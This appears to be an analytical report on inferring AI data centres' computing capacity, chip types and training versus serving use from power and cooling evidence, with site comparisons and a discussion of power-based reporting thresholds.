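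A service can save energy by sending each request to the smallest model that can handle it. In the simulation in *Intelligence per Watt*, four small models on Apple computers shared 80 million queries with Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model on an H200. Compared with sending every query to the large model, choosing the right model every time cut energy use by 80%, and choosing correctly 80% of the time cut it by 64%. Most of the saving came from using smaller models. The H200 processed only 16 queries at a time, so a busier data centre would already use less energy per query and would save less.

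## What can be inferred about a facility from its power draw?

A forecaster can estimate a site's peak computing capacity from its power capacity to within a factor of two or three, and more closely if they know the chip type. Large AI sites now operating range from about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power at Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia to about 1,240 at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. A forecaster cannot tell from power alone whether the chips are training or serving models, how busy they are, or how good the models are. A 100-megawatt site could do about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 90 days if it were full of H100s, or serve about 32,000 very fast streams of text at once if it were full of Rubins.

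### From cooling towers to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI usually starts with a site's cooling equipment, because the chips' electricity ends up as heat that the equipment has to remove. From the specifications of hundreds of products, it worked out how a cooling unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and the number of fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

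total power = IT power × peak ratio of total to IT power

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The peak ratio is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. Two more formulas turn IT power into computing:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × overhead for servers and network)

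H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip at 8 bits ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses cooling equipment to estimate the power capacity of a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. It leaves out one zone, which has few cooling towers and so probably holds no powerful AI chips. The other two zones have four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies such capacities by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, which gives about 216 megawatts.

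Three of the four buildings, with a combined 170 megawatts, appear to be running. One satellite image shows water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured ghosts around the fans, which means they were turning. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales, allowing four months between sale and use, to estimate that the buildings hold 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 older 910Bs. That works out to 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, close to Cunningham's figure of 1.44 for Huawei's chips at DeepSeek.

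The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The upper bound is about four times the lower, even though the owner makes its own chips and Cottier and Bye had a good idea of which ones it was selling.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause large errors in power estimates. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove much more heat. Since then, estimates from Epoch AI's model have fallen between 77% and 118% of reference values from other evidence, but the model had been tuned partly on those values.

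Even a correct figure for cooling capacity can leave IT power uncertain. For one of Google's buildings in Omaha, the model's estimate of cooling capacity is 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Yet Epoch AI lists only 79 megawatts of IT power for each building there, so some of the cooling may be spare.

Some sites have no cooling equipment that a satellite can see. Amazon cools its New Carlisle campus in Indiana by blowing air directly through the buildings, so Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on regulatory filings and press reports. It assumes a building there starts operating about five months after its roof is finished. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business confirmed that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings Epoch AI had counted as operational.

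Outsiders can check only part of this work. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method for calculating power but not detailed instructions for reading the images. SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model to companies and does not publish it.

### Computing per megawatt at six sites

The next table compares six sites. The IT power and computing figures come from Epoch AI, except those for Colossus 1. The last column divides computing by total power, using Epoch AI's standard ratios of 1.2 for Google and Amazon and 1.4 for the others.

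| Site | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per MW of IT power | Per MW of total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | 170 | 81,000 | 480 | 340 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 | 660 |
| Google Omaha | TPU v5 to v7 | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | 700 |
| Colossus 1 (early 2025) | H100, H200 | 200 to 290 | 200,000 | 690 to 1,000 | 670 to 710 |
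| Colossus 2 | B200, B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 | 850 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 | 880 |

Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 18 times as much computing as Horinger on 7 times the IT power. Nearly all of the 2.5-fold difference in computing per megawatt comes from the chips. Colossus 2 has 41% more computing than Google's Omaha facility per megawatt of IT power but only 21% more per megawatt of total power, presumably because Google's cooling is more efficient.

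The range for Colossus 1 comes from different ways of accounting for the same 200,000 chips. If every server drew its full rating of 10.2 kilowatts, the IT power alone would be about 290 megawatts. But Epoch AI gives 280 megawatts for the whole site, and Pilz and colleagues give about 300. Dividing those totals by 1.4 leaves only 200 to 214 megawatts for computing.

The 280-megawatt figure for Colossus 1 appears to be calculated rather than observed, because it is 2.0 times the rated power of the chips. Epoch AI uses the same multiple for a planned cluster of 131,072 B200s. Its later estimate of the power that all AI chips need uses a multiple of 2.5, which would put Colossus 1 at 350 megawatts. The site has since expanded with newer chips, and *Power & grid demand* lists it at 275,796 H100-equivalents and 352 megawatts, which is also consistent with a multiple of 2.0.

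A site's power supply is better evidence of the most it could draw than of what it needs, because owners may install spare capacity. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 198 megawatts of generation and 300 megawatts of grid power at Colossus 1, far more than any of these estimates.

Colossus 2 provides a better test, because its owner disclosed both the number of chips and their power in a stock-market filing. The first cluster has about 110,000 GB200s and 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets as server power. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives 2.17 kilowatts of IT power per chip. The method based on rated power gives 2.09 kilowatts, which is within 4% of that figure.

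The latest figures for Colossus 2 are less settled. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 megawatts of IT power, behind New Carlisle. Epoch AI now lists it at 1,246 megawatts and ranks it first.

If a site's chips are unknown, the industry average is a reasonable starting point. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 provide as much computing power as 20.2 million H100s and would take about 30 gigawatts of total power to run. That is about 670 H100-equivalents per megawatt of total power. New sites should be above this average because it includes older chips, though sites with Huawei's chips should be below it.

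The same conversion works for whole companies. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI converts it to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A large fleet probably contains a mix of chips, so using an average is safer for a company than for a single building.

### Do computing and power grow at consistent rates?

Since August 2024, the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. As yearly growth rates, these are

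2^(12/7) = 3.3 for computing and 2^(12/10) = 2.3 for power

Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives 1.4, so computing per watt would have risen about 40% a year. That matches the 40% yearly efficiency gain of the best chips and is close to the 34% that Pilz and colleagues found for supercomputers. Their doubling times of 9 months for computing and 13 months for power imply a yearly gain of about 30%.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the growth in computing is uncertain. The trend is based on only ten data points, some from the same site at different dates. When Epoch AI varied the estimates at random within their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Even if power grew exactly 2.3-fold a year, computing per watt could be growing anywhere from not at all to 2.2-fold a year. The records for computing and power can also belong to different sites.

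The check is also partly circular. Epoch AI derives most of its computing estimates from power capacity and the efficiency of the chips that each company probably uses. If it assumes that a 100-megawatt site has 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, it records 120,000. Dividing that total by 100 megawatts only recovers the assumed 1,200. The trend in computing per watt therefore mostly reflects the chips' data sheets and when Epoch AI assumes companies installed them.

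The estimates could also be circular in a second way, because Epoch AI uses its data on who owns which chips to infer what is in each data centre, but it partly built the ownership data from its data-centre estimates. The ownership data for xAI come from Epoch AI's analysis of xAI's sites. Epoch AI says it avoids this problem by using only the independent parts of the ownership data.

Comparing sites with disclosed chip counts is less circular. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 1,320 H100-equivalents per megawatt of server power. Colossus 1 opened 13 months earlier with H100s, which provide 780 per megawatt at the servers' rated power. The gain is 1.7-fold, or about 1.6-fold a year, which is faster than the trend, but two sites are too few to establish a growth rate.

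### A 100-megawatt site: training

The calculations in this example treat 100 megawatts as the total power at the electricity meter and assume that the site uses all of it. In SemiAnalysis's test of Llama 3 405B at BF16, H100s did about 2.8 × 10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule of site energy. In 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the site would therefore do

2.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule × 10⁸ joules per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds = 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

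That is enough to train Llama 3 405B on its 15 trillion tokens six times, or to complete about two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, roughly the size of a recent frontier run.

For other chips, the result depends on peak FLOP/s per megawatt and on utilisation. The lower figures in the next table use Epoch AI's overhead and utilisation of 41% at BF16 or 35.5% at FP8. The higher figures use SemiAnalysis's site power per chip and utilisation of 54% at BF16 or 39.5% at FP8. These utilisation rates come from H100s, and the table assumes that GB300s match them. Rubin's range is 0.9 to 1.2 times the GB300's, as Rubin's MLPerf results suggest.

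| Chips | Format | 90 days of training (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | BF16 | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| H100 | FP8 | 3.2 to 4.4 |
| GB300 | BF16 | 2.3 to 5.0 |
| GB300 | FP8 | 4.0 to 7.2 |
| Rubin | FP8 | 3.6 to 8.7 |

For H100s, the number format affects the result most. Switching from BF16 to FP8 raises it by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, while the difference in utilisation changes it by a factor of up to 1.3 and the difference in site power per chip by a factor of about 1.25.

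For GB300s, the assumed site power per chip matters about as much as the format, because the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.6. A forecaster who knew the chip count would not need this assumption.

For Rubins, the same uncertainty carries over, and the choice of model adds a factor of 1.3.

### A 100-megawatt site: serving

Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubins serving DeepSeek R1 produce 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt when each user receives 300 tokens per second. That figure already allows for cooling, so a 100-megawatt site would deliver

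96,446 × 100 = 9.6 million tokens per second

9.6 million ÷ 300 = 32,000 streams at once

At 1,000 tokens per answer, the site would finish about 9,600 answers a second. It could have far more than 32,000 users, because people spend most of their time reading or away from the screen.

H100s cannot provide the same service, since even GB200s are too slow for it. The H100 and GB200 figures below come from SemiAnalysis's cost data for the same model. Those data combine input and output tokens, with about eight input tokens for every output token, so dividing by nine gives the output alone.

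| Chips and format | Tokens/s per user | Output tokens/s from 100 MW (millions) | Streams at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 54 | 4.4 | 82,000 |
| H100, FP8 | 100 | 1.2 | 12,000 |
| GB200, FP8 | 54 | 37 | 690,000 |
| GB200, FP8 | 100 | 28 | 280,000 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 300 | 9.6 | 32,000 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 350 | 7.1 | 20,000 |

Serving speed per user affects these results more than any assumption affects the training results. An H100 site produces 3.6 times as many tokens at 54 tokens per second per user as at 100. A GB200 site serving at 100 produces three times as many tokens as a Rubin site serving at 300, even though Rubins are the better chips, so ranking the two sites by token count alone would put them in the wrong order.

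Rubin chips also produce many more tokens when each user receives them more slowly. In Nvidia's provisional agent test with Kimi K3, each chip produced about 1,300 tokens per second while each user received about 50. At 3.36 kilowatts of site power per chip, a 100-megawatt site would produce about 39 million tokens per second. That is four times the site's output with DeepSeek R1 at 300 tokens per second per user, although Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters.

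Two corrections apply to both training and serving. If the 100 megawatts are IT power, the site draws 120 to 140 megawatts in total, and every result rises by 20 to 40%. The results fall if the site runs below full capacity, and Epoch AI says average power consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At those levels, and with the same work per joule, 90 days of BF16 training on H100s would total 1.3 to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

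### What power capacity leaves open

Google Omaha shows how thoroughly power can hide the chip generation. Epoch AI gives each building 79 megawatts of IT power and infers the chips from the date it opens:

| Building | Start of operation | Added H100-equivalents | Per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,410 |
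| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 |

If the projections are right, the fifth building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first on the same power. A building's opening date is useful evidence of its chip generation, but it becomes less reliable as the building ages, because Google could replace the chips without any visible change outside.

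Power capacity also doesn't show how a facility's computing is split between training and serving. Epoch AI lists three users at Colossus 2: Anthropic, the coding company Cursor, and SpaceXAI, which owns the chips. Each may divide its share among experiments, training and serving, and change the division from week to week. Epoch AI also notes that a site may not work as a single training cluster, even if a network connects all its servers. A training run can also span several campuses, though this is still uncommon.

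Uncertainty about how a site divides its power between training and serving is hard to quantify, because the two have different outputs. A site that used half its power for each would produce half the training computation and half the tokens in the example above. A forecaster who assumed that all the power went to training would overestimate the site's training computation by a factor of two. Reinforcement learning blurs the split further, since a training run can spend most of its time generating text, as serving does.

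A site's average load is uncertain because satellite images only show how much power it could draw. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running, but spinning fans and warm equipment do not show whether it is at 50% or 90% of capacity. Backup generators are also an imperfect guide to peak power. Operators often install enough for the whole site, but some of the largest AI sites have much less.

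Model quality is the hardest thing to infer from power draw. Ho's best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given model quality tenfold a year, so a run of 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model as good as one that needed 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. At the ends of Ho's range, the earlier run would have needed 4.4 × 10²⁶ or 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a 25-fold spread that is much wider than the range for any chip in the training table.

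Missing sites are a further problem when estimating a country's or the world's computing. Epoch AI covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total power. It estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts, which makes them harder to find.

### Can a power trace tell training from serving?

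A power trace, which records how a site's draw changes over time, contains more information than a single capacity figure. The evidence that it can be used to distinguish training from serving is indirect, because it comes from measurements of chips, servers and racks rather than tests on whole sites.

The strongest sign that a facility is training models would be power swings synchronised across its chips. A training site's draw should also drop whenever a failed chip stops the run. At a serving site, the short power swings from separate copies of a model partly cancel out, and the total draw is more likely to follow the number of users through the day.

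Average power draw is a poor guide to whether a facility is training or serving models, because both can draw similar amounts. H100 servers training GPT-3 drew 75% of their rated power. An H100 generating text draws 43% of its rated power with one request and 83% with 128, according to Chen and colleagues' power curve. A busy serving site could therefore look much like a training site on a monthly electricity bill.

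Swings in power draw are a weaker clue at facilities with Nvidia's newer racks, because the racks' capacitors and energy storage smooth the pattern that a substation meter would record. Readings from inside the building, before the smoothing, would be more informative.

Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to classify from power draw because it mixes training and inference. An operator can also run batch jobs at night to keep the chips busy, which would remove the daily rhythm of serving from the facility's power draw.

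Satellites cannot supply a power trace. For example, Epoch AI has only seven high-resolution images of Horinger, where construction began in October 2023. A trace has to come from the operator, the utility or a sensor near the site. If the operator cooperates, an inspector could get better evidence from job records or network traffic than from power draw.

### What a power threshold would catch

A government might want to require reports from every site above a certain power level, because power is easier to check than computing. Epoch AI uses a similar rule for its list, which generally includes sites with about 100 megawatts or more of IT power when fully built.

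A fixed power threshold corresponds to more computing as chips improve. Based on Omaha's figures, 100 megawatts of IT power held about 51,000 H100-equivalents in a building that opened in 2024 and 141,000 in one that opened in mid-2026, and would hold 508,000 in one opening in mid-2028. If computing per watt rises 1.4-fold a year, a threshold of 100 megawatts has to fall to 51 after two years and 19 after five to keep matching the same amount of computing.

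A reporting threshold based on power also treats chips of different efficiency unequally. A 100-megawatt site with as many H100-equivalents per megawatt as Horinger would have 48,000 in total and would have to report, while an 80-megawatt site that matched Colossus 2 would be exempt with 95,000.

Even a 100-megawatt threshold could miss large training runs. The H100 site in the worked example would need 46 megawatts of total power to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. With GB300s at FP8, 14 to 25 megawatts would be enough. A developer willing to wait a year could do the same run at an 11-megawatt H100 site. Developers could also split a run between several sites that are each below the threshold.

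A rule based on power draw would also catch sites that only serve finished models. Such sites may matter to a regulator because they determine how many copies of a model can run at once, but their operators would have no new training runs to report. Power draw works better as a first filter to identify large sites, where inspectors can then ask for chip counts and records of use. A rule meant to cover every frontier training run would need to count computation directly.
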